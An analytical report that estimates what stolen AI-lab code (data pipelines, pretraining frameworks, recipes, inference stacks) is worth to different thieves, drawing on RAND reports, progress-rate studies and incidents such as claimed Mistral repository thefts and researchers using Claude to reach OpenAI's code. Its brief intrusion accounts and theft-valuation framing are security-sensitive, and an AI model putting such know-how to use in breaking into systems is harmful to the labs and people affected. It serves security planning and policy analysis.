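# Which AI lab codebases are worth most to a thief

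## What an AI lab's code consists of, and who would steal it

Frontier AI companies, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. Training produces a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and most writing on AI theft concerns that file. A thief might also want the lab's software for training the model, testing it and running it for customers.

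*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, covers weights and leaves source code out of its scope. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers "algorithmic insights", its term for techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, whether these are in code, in documents or in someone's head. It does not assess how much harm the theft of any particular insight would do, and leaves each company to judge that for itself. There appears to be no authoritative public ranking of lab codebases by their worth to a thief.

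### From web page to served model

A lab's code falls roughly into five bodies, and a new language model passes through all of them.

The data pipeline starts with billions of raw web pages. It strips out menus and advertising, drops near-duplicates, scores the remaining text for quality and sorts it by type. One file might hold a filter that keeps a page only if a small classifier scores it above 0.7 and no more than a fifth of its lines repeat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include cleaning and filtering methods among their examples of algorithmic insights because these methods can materially affect how well the finished model performs.

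The cleaned text then goes to the pretraining framework. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and the framework adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text. A large model and its working data do not fit on one chip, so the framework splits them across thousands, synchronizes the chips, and regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, in case a machine fails. One file in the framework might contain the function that assigns each chip its slice of the weights and gathers the slices when a calculation needs them.

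A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant or a programmer. Reinforcement-learning infrastructure has the model attempt tasks many times, scores each attempt and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader, which does the scoring, is either ordinary code or another model. For a programming task, it might be a file that copies the model's answer into a sealed container, runs the project's tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail.

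Labs use evaluation tooling from a model's first checkpoints to its release. It includes test questions, graders that mark the answers, and harnesses, the code that gives a model tools, manages its context and takes it through a task. A typical file might list 200 unpublished problems, with a time limit and the tools allowed for each. Researchers use the results to choose between training methods and to check finished models for dangerous abilities.

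Finally, the inference stack serves the model to users. It groups requests from many people into one batch and manages the memory that holds the intermediate results of each conversation. One file might divide that memory into small fixed-size pages, so short and long conversations can share a chip without much waste. Reinforcement learning also needs an inference stack to generate the model's attempts, so in practice the two codebases overlap.

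Real repositories are less tidy. In May 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to hold nearly 450 private repositories from the French lab Mistral. The archive names listed in Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* include `mistral-inference-internal`, `mistral-finetune-internal` and `chatbot-security-evaluation`. Other names refer to a dashboard, a finance agent and what appears to be a tender involving the drug company Pfizer. OpenAI instead kept most of its code in a single repository, known as a monorepo. People cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* said anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls.

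### Framework code and recipe

Each of the five codebases contains framework code and a recipe, and a thief would value them differently. Framework code is general software that runs a stage of the work. The recipe is the specific settings, data mixtures, schedules and recorded results that determine what the framework does on a given run.

Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models, illustrates the difference. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes OLMo-core, a framework that compiles the model into faster code, uses custom routines for some of the heaviest operations and writes checkpoints in the background so that the chips do not sit idle. With it, each chip processed 1,960 tokens per second for the version with 32 billion weights, about 41% of the chip's theoretical capacity, and 7,700 tokens per second, or 43%, for the version with 7 billion. These figures measure speed, so they would be much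 the same even if the training text were very poor.

The recipe for the same run consists of tables of settings for each stage of training and the order in which the model trains on different kinds of data. One setting, the learning rate, controls how far each batch of text moves the weights. Training can become unstable if the rate is too high, and a rate that is too low wastes computation. A recipe file might be forty lines long. It might raise the learning rate to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps and then gradually lower it to a tenth of that. It might draw 70% of the text from the web, 15% from code and the rest from books and papers, then switch to a smaller, cleaner set near the end of training.

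A forty-line configuration is easy to type, but the experiments that showed what to put in it are expensive. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. They also cite analysts who estimated the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That hardware served other work too, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing, but the gap gives some idea of how much a lab can spend to arrive at one configuration.

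Recipes are also easier to carry away. Some insights fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, while a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge the small insights harder to protect because one person can memorise them. In a scenario they invented, an employee pastes a full training recipe into a shared Slack channel, and they value the recipe at hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computation. That figure is not an estimate for any real lab.

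### Why weights work at once and code does not

To use a stolen model, a thief who has its weights needs only enough computing power to run it and its architecture, meaning the structure the weights fit into. The weights may reveal the architecture. RAND's 2024 report put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, against reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those prices are old, but they show how much of the cost a thief avoids by stealing the weights.

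A thief who steals training code still needs chips, data and engineers to train a model with it. At the speed reported for the larger Olmo 3 model, a thousand chips would get through a trillion tokens in about six days, while a single server with eight chips would need about two years. The thief also needs web pages to run the filters on and tasks for the graders to score. Engineers have to make the code run elsewhere, because a lab writes it for its own clusters, storage and internal libraries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also conclude that a stolen training recipe has value only for an actor with the computing power, data and talent to carry it out, although others might sell it on or use it to close one particular gap. Inference code is a partial exception, since a thief could apply it to an openly available model without any training.

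One advantage of code over weights for a thief is that it can stay useful for longer. Stolen weights give the thief one model, which will become outdated, whereas a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Someone who stole it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have used the method to improve every model they built later.

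Code is also much smaller than model weights. In a 2024 report, RAND estimated that frontier weights take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice. The data TeamPCP claimed to have stolen from Mistral totaled about five gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

### Four kinds of thief

What stolen code is worth therefore depends a good deal on who has it.

A rival with comparable compute already has data, engineers and a working framework. Switching to the stolen framework would probably take months, so the rival would do better to compare the stolen code with its own, test each promising setting or filter in a small run, and keep whatever helped. Notes on failed experiments could be nearly as useful as notes on successful ones, because they would save the rival from repeating the failures.

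A state-backed lab with less compute would want anything that gets more out of each chip. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. On that trend, a recipe one year ahead of public knowledge would let a lab reach a given result with about a third of the computation. The gain may be smaller in practice because a framework tuned to chips the lab cannot buy would need rewriting, though data filters and schedules should transfer more easily. Such a lab can also be patient and recruit insiders. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing confidential AI material on behalf of China.

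Criminals such as TeamPCP cannot train a frontier model, so they can only sell what they steal. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group wanted about $25,000 for the Mistral files, promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to bid and threatened to publish everything if nobody paid within a week. That price is not a reliable measure of the code's value. Mistral said the files did not come from its core repositories, which would explain a low price. Being unable to inspect the files properly, or to be sure that the seller will not sell them again, would also lower what a buyer would pay. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported in September that code then on sale looked much like the May haul.

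An intruder who wants to break in again may have no interest in AI methods. Source code can contain passwords and access keys, show how internal systems connect and expose bugs to exploit later. The campaign that hit Mistral also compromised two OpenAI employees' systems, which had access to a limited set of internal repositories. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026) reported that the attackers obtained credentials there and that OpenAI replaced the affected security certificates. The code for a billing dashboard may be as useful to such an intruder as the code for a pretraining framework, and either can lose much of its value once the company changes its keys.

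### RAND's attacker classes

RAND sorts attackers by resources rather than motive. Both of its reports use the same five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), each with a matching level of protection.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker, acting opportunistically | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
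| OC3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by a leading cyber power | 1,000, years ahead of public methods | Years | Up to $1 billion |

An insider counts as OC3 despite having far less money, because a senior researcher already has the access that outsiders would have to gain. A rival that hired industrial spies would also count as OC3. A state-backed lab could call on OC4 attackers or, for a high priority, OC5 attackers.

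The budgets date from 2024 and may now overstate what an attack costs. In July 2026 researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account, and from there into OpenAI's code. The wider project took three people two months and less than $3,000 in AI usage, according to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*. That figure excludes their pay, and they had a version of Claude reserved for qualified security practitioners, but it is still well within the OC2 limit.

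### No frontier lab's full training code in public

There is no known case of a frontier lab's complete training code becoming public. A few incidents have come near it.

The Hacktron researchers could read files in OpenAI's monorepo and proposed a harmless change to one document as proof. They said they stopped once they realised they could reach sensitive data, and OpenAI's own review found only "limited reads". Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI* cites people familiar with the company's systems who described the monorepo as a large store of algorithmic secrets. OpenAI says it does not hold critical details of the models. Both OpenAI and those people say the weights are not in it, and there are no reports that anybody published the code.

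TeamPCP said its Mistral files covered training, fine-tuning, benchmarking and inference. If Mistral's account is right, those files are still not the core of the company's work.

In the largest confirmed exposure, a packaging mistake in 2026 made public more than 500,000 lines of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and developers copied them within hours. Only about 1.6% of that code dealt with the model itself, according to Republic World's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Leak Sparks Panic*. The rest was harness code for handling long conversations, running commands and checking permissions.

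Complete training code is available for some smaller models. *Puro-2B* (2026) lists several, including Instella-3B and OLMoE, that were released with their weights, training data and code. These releases show what a complete codebase contains, but not what a frontier lab has added to it. Nobody outside the labs can compare the private code with its public equivalent, so any outside estimate of its worth is indirect.

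## How to measure what a stolen codebase is worth

The few analysts who have compared stolen code with stolen weights mostly ask which a lab should protect first. None of them says how much a particular body of code would help a thief.

### Code against weights

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that labs needed to protect their "algorithmic secrets", the key technical breakthroughs behind future systems, "starting yesterday". He considered protecting model weights slightly less urgent, because a model like GPT-4 was not yet powerful enough to help China much if stolen without the methods used to build it. He estimated that compute efficiency improved roughly threefold a year, and expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their work secret. On that basis, he thought the secrets could be worth as much as ten to a hundred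 times more computing power. By comparison, he guessed that American export controls on chips had raised Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold.

Aschenbrenner expected the priorities to change once models could do AI research, since a thief could then use stolen weights to help develop the next model. That point is closer than it was in 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites reports from AI companies that their own models already speed up their research. The argument for leaving the protection of weights until later is therefore weaker, but the argument for protecting methods still holds.

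Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call certain insights "in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model", since a method can outlast the model, but they don't say which insights. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Even so, they accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights more heavily than its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

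*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI development, proposes ranking everything a lab learned in the past month by usefulness and taking the top 10 kilobytes of plain text, about 1,700 words. It counts a lab as secure against a given class of attacker if the lab has a 95% chance of losing no more than one of those kilobytes.

Dean then compares that kilobyte with a two-terabyte file of weights and says the theft needs "around a million times" less bandwidth. The ratio is actually about two billion, since two terabytes is 2 × 10¹² bytes and a kilobyte is 10³. The corrected figure strengthens his point that secrets are harder to contain than weights. If a company let only one gigabyte a day leave its data centre, the weights would take five and a half years to get out, and the kilobyte would take less than a tenth of a second.

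The 10-kilobyte measure is useful for thinking about leaks but doesn't help much in valuing a codebase. It works only if somebody can rank a lab's information by usefulness, which is the hard part. It also leaves out anything more than a month old, which is most of what a codebase contains. It does show that the size of a haul is a poor guide to its worth. The five gigabytes that TeamPCP claimed to have taken from Mistral would be half a million times larger than Dean's 10 kilobytes, but might include none of the information that would qualify for them.

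### Five tests

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six properties. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily an insight leaks, while transferability and shelf life affect how much an adversary would want it. These properties suit a single technique, but a codebase holds thousands of techniques of very different quality, along with plain engineering and sometimes passwords, so valuing one requires slightly different questions.

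| Test | Question | Closest RAND property |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the public equivalent | What does the code do that free software and published methods do not? | Observability |
| Share of the value in the code | How much of the benefit leaves with the files? | Medium |
| Portability | Would it work on the thief's chips, models and tasks? | Transferability |
| Shelf life | How long until others publish it, discover it or overtake it? | Shelf life |
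| Use as a step to further theft | Does it help an intruder reach weights, data or other systems? | None |

The marginal value of a stolen codebase is what a thief gains beyond what anyone can already download. The fair comparison is with the best public software today, regardless of what was available when the lab wrote its own. A framework that took fifty engineers three years to build may be worth almost nothing to a thief if a free one now does the same job. Observability also matters because outsiders tend to copy what they can see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the idea of reasoning models as an example of something competitors could easily notice and reverse-engineer, and a subtle training trick as an example of something nearly invisible from outside.

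A thief who copies a codebase may not get all of its value. A table of training settings keeps most of its value when copied, but a program that schedules work around one cluster's faults may be of little use without that cluster or the engineers who know why each workaround is there. Without the lab's documents or staff, a thief may learn from the code what the lab does but not why.

RAND's version of portability covers other model families, hardware, tasks and kinds of data. For a codebase, it also has to cover dependence on the lab's internal systems. Within a single file, the idea may be portable even when the software isn't, because a competent engineer can often understand a routine that won't run elsewhere and rewrite it.

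An insight's shelf life, as RAND defines it, depends on how soon better techniques will replace it and how soon somebody else will find it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

None of RAND's six properties covers how useful a stolen codebase is for further theft, because the properties describe techniques, not the access keys and bugs that come with a codebase.

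The table leaves out RAND's size and access factors, which affect the odds of a theft more than what the thief gains. The tests don't add up to a score, because a bad failure on any of the first four can cancel good results on the others. For example, code that is far ahead of its public equivalent is worth little if it runs on only one cluster or will be public next month. The fifth test, whether the code helps a thief steal more, counts separately because it does not depend on the other four.

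### Two formulas, as illustrations

A rough calculation can express a technical advantage in money and time. The inputs here are round numbers and do not come from any lab.

A compute multiplier, c, is the factor by which a technique cuts the computation needed for the same result. A training run that would cost C without the technique costs C/c with it, so the saving is

C(1 − 1/c).

For time, suppose that public methods improve g-fold each year. After t years they have improved by a factor of gᵗ. The technique therefore puts its owner ahead by however long public methods take to improve by a factor of c. Setting gᵗ equal to c gives a lead of

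t = ln c / ln g years.

The table shows the results of both formulas for a $500 million run. A multiplier of 1.1 stands for a modest improvement and 2 for a very good one.

| Compute multiplier | Saving on the run | Lead if g = 3 | Lead if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1.1 | $45 million | 1.0 month | 0.6 months |
| c = 2 | $250 million | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |

Even the modest improvement saves a lot of money, because the run is so expensive. But public methods soon catch up. At g = 3, they improve by about 20% in two months, so a thief who spent those months getting a 10% improvement out of stolen code, and ignored published work in the meantime, would have gained more from the published work.

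The lead is how far ahead the thief is, and shelf life is how long that lasts. If new public methods work alongside the stolen technique, the thief could stay a month ahead for years, until somebody publishes the technique or makes it redundant. If the new methods remove the same waste in another way, the lead starts to shrink at once.

The saving depends on the thief's budget, not the victim's. A thief whose training runs cost $5 million each would save $2.5 million per run with the technique that halves the cost. A well-funded lab would probably still spend its whole budget and train a better model. Neither formula subtracts the cost of getting the stolen code to work.

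For software that only runs the same calculations faster, c has to measure the reduction in chip time. The saving formula still works if the bill depends on chip time. The lead formula fits less well, because most estimates of g are based on the number of calculations and don't include how quickly the chips perform them.

### Adding up several codebases

The benefits of several stolen codebases multiply only if their techniques act on the same part of the computing bill and neither reduces the other's effect. Two techniques that each halve the computation would then make a fourfold multiplier. On the $500 million run they would save $375 million, because the second technique halves the cost that remains after the first.

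A training run might spend $300 million on pretraining and $200 million on reinforcement learning. If one technique halves the first cost and another halves the second, together they save $250 million, an overall multiplier of 2. Gains can multiply when they apply to the same stage. For example, if an inference stack generates attempts twice as fast and a reinforcement-learning recipe needs half as many, generating them costs a quarter as much.

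The gains from techniques that act on the same computation may still overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this on small language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They varied one component at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) or the method of tracking word order, and measured how much computation each model needed to reach a fixed error. Then they changed the components together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the kind of network common before the transformer, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

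At g = 3, the predicted figure would mean a lead of 2.8 years and the measured one 1.9 years. The savings on the $500 million run differ much less, at $477 million and $437 million, because either multiplier would remove most of the cost. The experiment covered components of one model, and gains from separate codebases could overlap more or less than these did. Without a joint test, the product of several multipliers is a guess that is probably too high.

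### How fast public methods improve

The lead formula depends on g, and estimates of g vary widely. The threefold figure that RAND uses comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. Ho later surveyed such estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. He gives the 2024 study's estimate a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

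Several other estimates are close to threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score was falling five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. It then looked only at open models, to exclude the effects of competition, and divided out the falling cost of hardware. The remaining improvement, about threefold a year, was attributed to better algorithms, but this figure is for running models, not training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical essay revised in February 2026, collects similar numbers, including a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

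*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how much extra computation improves a model, and attributed the remaining progress to better methods. It estimated that remaining progress at fivefold a year using the first LLaMA family (interval 2 to 10) and fourfold using the second (interval 1 to 10).

Higher estimates usually include more kinds of progress. Ho's own best guess is about tenfold a year once post-training (the work on a model after pretraining) is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he says he might give a different answer on another day. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing level of capability falls. For each level, MIRI drew a trend line through the models that had reached it with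 the least computation so far. A weighted average of the slopes came to about sixtyfold a year.

Such lines often rest on a handful of models. Ho gives an extreme example: GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and roughly matched it with about a fifth of the computation. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 200 million times in a year. The sixtyfold figure is far less implausible, but it still depends heavily on which models are on the line and on guesses about how much computation closed labs used.

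A thief's lead depends heavily on g. A twofold multiplier gives a lead of 7.6 months at threefold annual progress, 3.6 months at tenfold and two months at sixtyfold. Estimates of efficiency progress also differed by an order of magnitude in a model of whether AI research could accelerate itself without more chips or people, and Tadepalli found that this one input accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

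Another problem with applying these estimates to theft is that the formula requires the rate at which *public* methods improve, but the data often include closed models that benefited from unpublished ones. The 2024 study also assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time. Ho now calls that assumption clearly false, and cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that correcting it could cut the estimated rate to as little as a ninth. A thief hopes to gain from the differences between labs' software, and a model that assumes there are none can't be used to measure them.

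"Algorithmic progress" also includes much work on data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better training text explains most of it. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published in September 2026, compares model designs and datasets from 2019 onwards. Its results suggest a similar conclusion, although Patel and Han call the simplest reading of them naive. If they are broadly right, a large part of any compute multiplier comes from the data pipeline, even when it appears as a pretraining run that needs less compute.

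### Gains that grow with the size of the run

If we use a single value of c, we assume that a technique helps a small run as much as a large one. Gundlach and colleagues found this roughly true of most techniques they tested, but badly wrong for the most important one.

Gundlach and colleagues started from a 2024 study's finding that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, the changes they tested explained less than a tenfold gain in total, and most gave less than a twofold gain each. Published estimates for other innovations explained less than another tenfold gain. They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Epoch AI reads their results as showing that the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3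 × 10¹⁶.

Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to early transformers. Chinchilla scaling, which better balances model size and training text, gives another 3.7-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues could account for 3,360-fold progress in total, or about 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

Those two big gains, the transformer (2017) and Chinchilla scaling (2022), are public, so a thief doesn't need to steal them. If the unpublished improvements in a lab's code resemble the smaller changes in the experiments, most would have multipliers closer to 1.1 than 2. A lab could still have found the next large improvement and kept it secret. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on that possibility, and past averages can't rule it out.

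A technique that helps more as computation increases is worth most to a thief with a large cluster, and might be worth almost nothing to one with a small cluster. A rival that tests each stolen technique in a small run could also discard the best one because its advantage appears only at larger scale. Or it could keep techniques that stop helping at that scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A lab's records of which ideas worked in large tests could therefore be worth more than the code for any one of them, because the tests would be so expensive to repeat.

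A codebase's measured advantage also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs, an older architecture, grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A lab could therefore truthfully report enormous internal progress over an old model while having little that a thief could not get from current public software.

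The evidence for all this comes from very small models, with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights. Ho notes that the projection to frontier budgets spans about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets or reinforcement learning, where much recent progress has occurred. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lacked the data to test for scale effects and assumed there were none. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says there is good evidence that scale-dependent algorithms are very important. The exact multipliers at frontier scale are much less certain.

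### What the lag of open models can tell us

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, offer a rough check on all these numbers. If secret methods gave the closed labs an enormous advantage, open models should be far behind.

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones on public tests. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that they had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had put the lag at three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched what GPT-5.4 had achieved 3.4 months before, although the best closed model was by then well ahead of both.

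Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on a visual test about assembling IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would make the lag nearer eight months, though poor hosting of open models may have exaggerated the difference.

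The lead formula can also be reversed to convert a lag into a multiplier, with c = gᵗ. A four-month lag corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.4 if public methods improve threefold a year, and 1.8 if they improve sixfold. For eight months, the multipliers are 2.1 and 3.3. All four are well below Aschenbrenner's ten- to hundredfold. A tenfold advantage would need a lead of 2.1 years at threefold progress or 1.3 years at sixfold.

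His estimate was for secrets that labs managed to keep, so this doesn't prove him wrong. He expected the secrets to leak, and widespread leaking would produce a short lag. On its own, a short lag could mean either that the secrets are worth little or that valuable ones have already leaked.

Unequal compute complicates the comparison. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about eleven times as high, at 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 came out five and a half months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the capabilities index against GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. If both developers had equally good methods at any given date, the one with an eleventh of the compute would need 2.2 years to catch up if methods became three times as efficient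 each year, or 1.4 years if they became six times as efficient, so something more than made up for Moonshot's smaller compute.

One possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training computation. The reduction looks so large partly because the usual accounting leaves out the computation used to train the stronger model. If open developers distil from closed models, they get some of the benefit of the secret methods without seeing any code, so the lag understates what those methods are worth. Moonshot may also have good methods of its own. Developers can publish a model's weights while keeping its code and data secret, so the lag partly reflects the difference between one developer's secrets and another's.

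Dean expects labs' internal models to be ahead of their released ones, and comparing public release dates also misses that part of the lead.

The lag therefore sets a reasonable ceiling on what a stolen codebase is worth to a thief who only wants a model about as good as today's best. That thief can wait four to eight months and download one for free, as long as open developers keep up and keep publishing. The codebase could be worth more to a thief who wants to overtake the leading labs. Distillation can cheaply reproduce what a stronger model already does, but as Ho points out, it does not take a developer further. Getting ahead requires better methods or more computation, and a stolen recipe could supply the methods.

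## Pretraining frameworks

A pretraining framework runs one training calculation across thousands of chips for weeks or months. NVIDIA, Google and several open developers publish frameworks that can do this for very large models. A lab's private framework is therefore worth stealing only for what it does better than the public ones, or for the training recipe that comes with it.

### Splitting a model over thousands of chips

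Frameworks divide the work in four main ways and usually combine them.

With data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. At the end of each step they combine their gradients, the calculated corrections to the weights, so every copy gets the same update.

Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices inside each layer across chips. The chips have to exchange partial results in every layer, so this works best within one server, where the connections are fastest.

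Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers of the model. Small batches of text move from group to group as on an assembly line, and some chips sit idle at the start and end of each step.

Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. The framework places the experts on different chips, sends each token to the few experts selected for it and collects the results. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on six openly documented models from a university in Abu Dhabi. In the largest, most layers have 192 experts, and each token uses eight of them. If eight chips shared a layer's experts equally, each chip would hold 24.

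A hypothetical 64-layer model might be spread across sixteen groups of eight chips, with four layers in each group. The eight chips in a group would split every matrix between them. Each copy of the model would use 128 chips, so 1,024 chips could train eight copies at the same time on different text.

Chips do no useful work while they wait for data, so a framework tries to send one set of results while the chips calculate the next. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (NVIDIA, 2026) estimates that, without optimisation, moving tokens between experts can take up to 60% of training time in a model like DeepSeek-V3. But *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) found that sending data during calculations sometimes slowed the calculations by more time than it saved.

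In ordinary training all the chips work in step, so one failure stops the whole run. The framework has to find the faulty machine, replace it, reload the latest checkpoint and repeat any steps taken since it was saved. The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so a crash in its largest run would have wasted at most about 8 billion of the 15 trillion training tokens.

### What better utilisation is worth

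Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful calculations for the model. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the basic sums of machine learning. For one chip,

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / peak operations per second.

Training takes about six operations per token for each weight the token uses. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and trained at 1,960 tokens per second per chip, which works out to 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each chip. NVIDIA's H100 chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the MFU is about 38%. The published figure is 41%, probably because the six-operation rule leaves out some of the computation.

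At a fixed price per chip-hour, the cost of a run is inversely proportional to its MFU. Raising MFU from 40% to 50% cuts chip time by 20%, so a $500 million run would cost $400 million and a 100-day run would take 80 days.

Published figures often leave out time lost to failures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% during steady training, but 18% with the slow steps after each restart included.

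### The public frameworks

Megatron Core, NVIDIA's open-source library, supports all four kinds of parallelism. It also includes DeepEP, a package for moving tokens between experts. DeepSeek released DeepEP in 2025 along with other parts of its training software. TorchTitan, from the developers of PyTorch, and Google's MaxText are other public pretraining frameworks, and MaxText also runs on Google's own chips.

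NVIDIA publishes speeds but not utilisation, so the utilisation figures in the table are its H100 speeds divided by the chip's 16-bit peak. The peak comes from *Mecellem Models* (2026), a report on Turkish legal models whose developers also used Megatron Core.

| Model | Framework | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175-billion-weight model | MegaScale (ByteDance) | 12,288 GPUs | 55% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | OLMo-core, 2025 version | H100s | 41% |
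| DeepSeek-V3, 685 billion weights | Megatron Core | 1,024 H100s | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | Megatron Core | 256 H100s | 32% |
| Turkish models, 1.7 and 4 billion weights | Megatron Core | Up to 400 H100s | 19–21% |

The ByteDance figure comes from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults. The 37% for DeepSeek-V3 is inflated because NVIDIA ran part of the test's arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is about twice as high. NVIDIA also forced every expert to receive an equal share of the tokens, which doesn't happen in real training.

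Even allowing for that, teams using the same free framework get very different results. Small models are often hard to run efficiently, which may explain much of the Turkish team's low figure. But NVIDIA warns that the same model needs different settings on different chips, with too many combinations to try them all. A team at 20% could halve its costs by reaching 40%. NVIDIA's tuning guide is an easier place to start than a stolen framework written for someone else's cluster.

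On newer chips, NVIDIA reports 1,233 trillion operations per second per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300s. Tao and colleagues report 858 trillion for a model with 1.2 trillion weights on 512 B300s. The models and settings differ too much to rank the frameworks by these figures, but both frameworks can handle models as large as the biggest open ones.

### What open teams built on, and what went wrong

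Ai2, the American non-profit that built Olmo 3, had to rebuild much of its framework within about a year. The old version gathered each layer's full weights just before using them and discarded them afterwards. That suited Olmo 3, where every token uses every weight. In a mixture-of-experts model, it meant moving every expert's weights even though each token needed only a few experts, and training slowed as the team added more. The new version keeps the experts in place and sends each token to the ones it needs.

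Tao and colleagues also describe what they tried and dropped, including two ways of overlapping work and a method for storing intermediate results in ordinary memory. A rival would want that kind of record from a private codebase, and this one is published for free. The team used AI tools to help write the framework and its low-level routines, so others can probably now write their own more cheaply too.

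Arcee, an American company, trained its Trinity Large model with a modified TorchTitan on 2,048 B300 GPUs. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), upgrading PyTorch partway through made training about 5% faster. A thief would have to merge such improvements into a stolen private framework by hand.

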